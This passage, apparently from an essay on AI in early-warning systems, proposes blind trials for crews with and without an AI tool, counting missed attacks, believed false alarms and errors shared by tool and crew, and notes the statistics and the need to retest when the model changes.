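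Claims about warning are easier to test. Crews with and without the AI tool could face the same mixture of false alarms and simulated attacks, without knowing which was which. Testers would count both the attacks each crew missed and the false alarms it believed, since a tool can reduce one by increasing the other. They would also need to count how often the tool and the crew got the same case wrong. A crew would have to dismiss about 3,000 false alarms in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it believes fewer than one in 1,000. That would take many exercises, but it is possible. The testers would have to repeat the tests whenever a supplier replaced the model.
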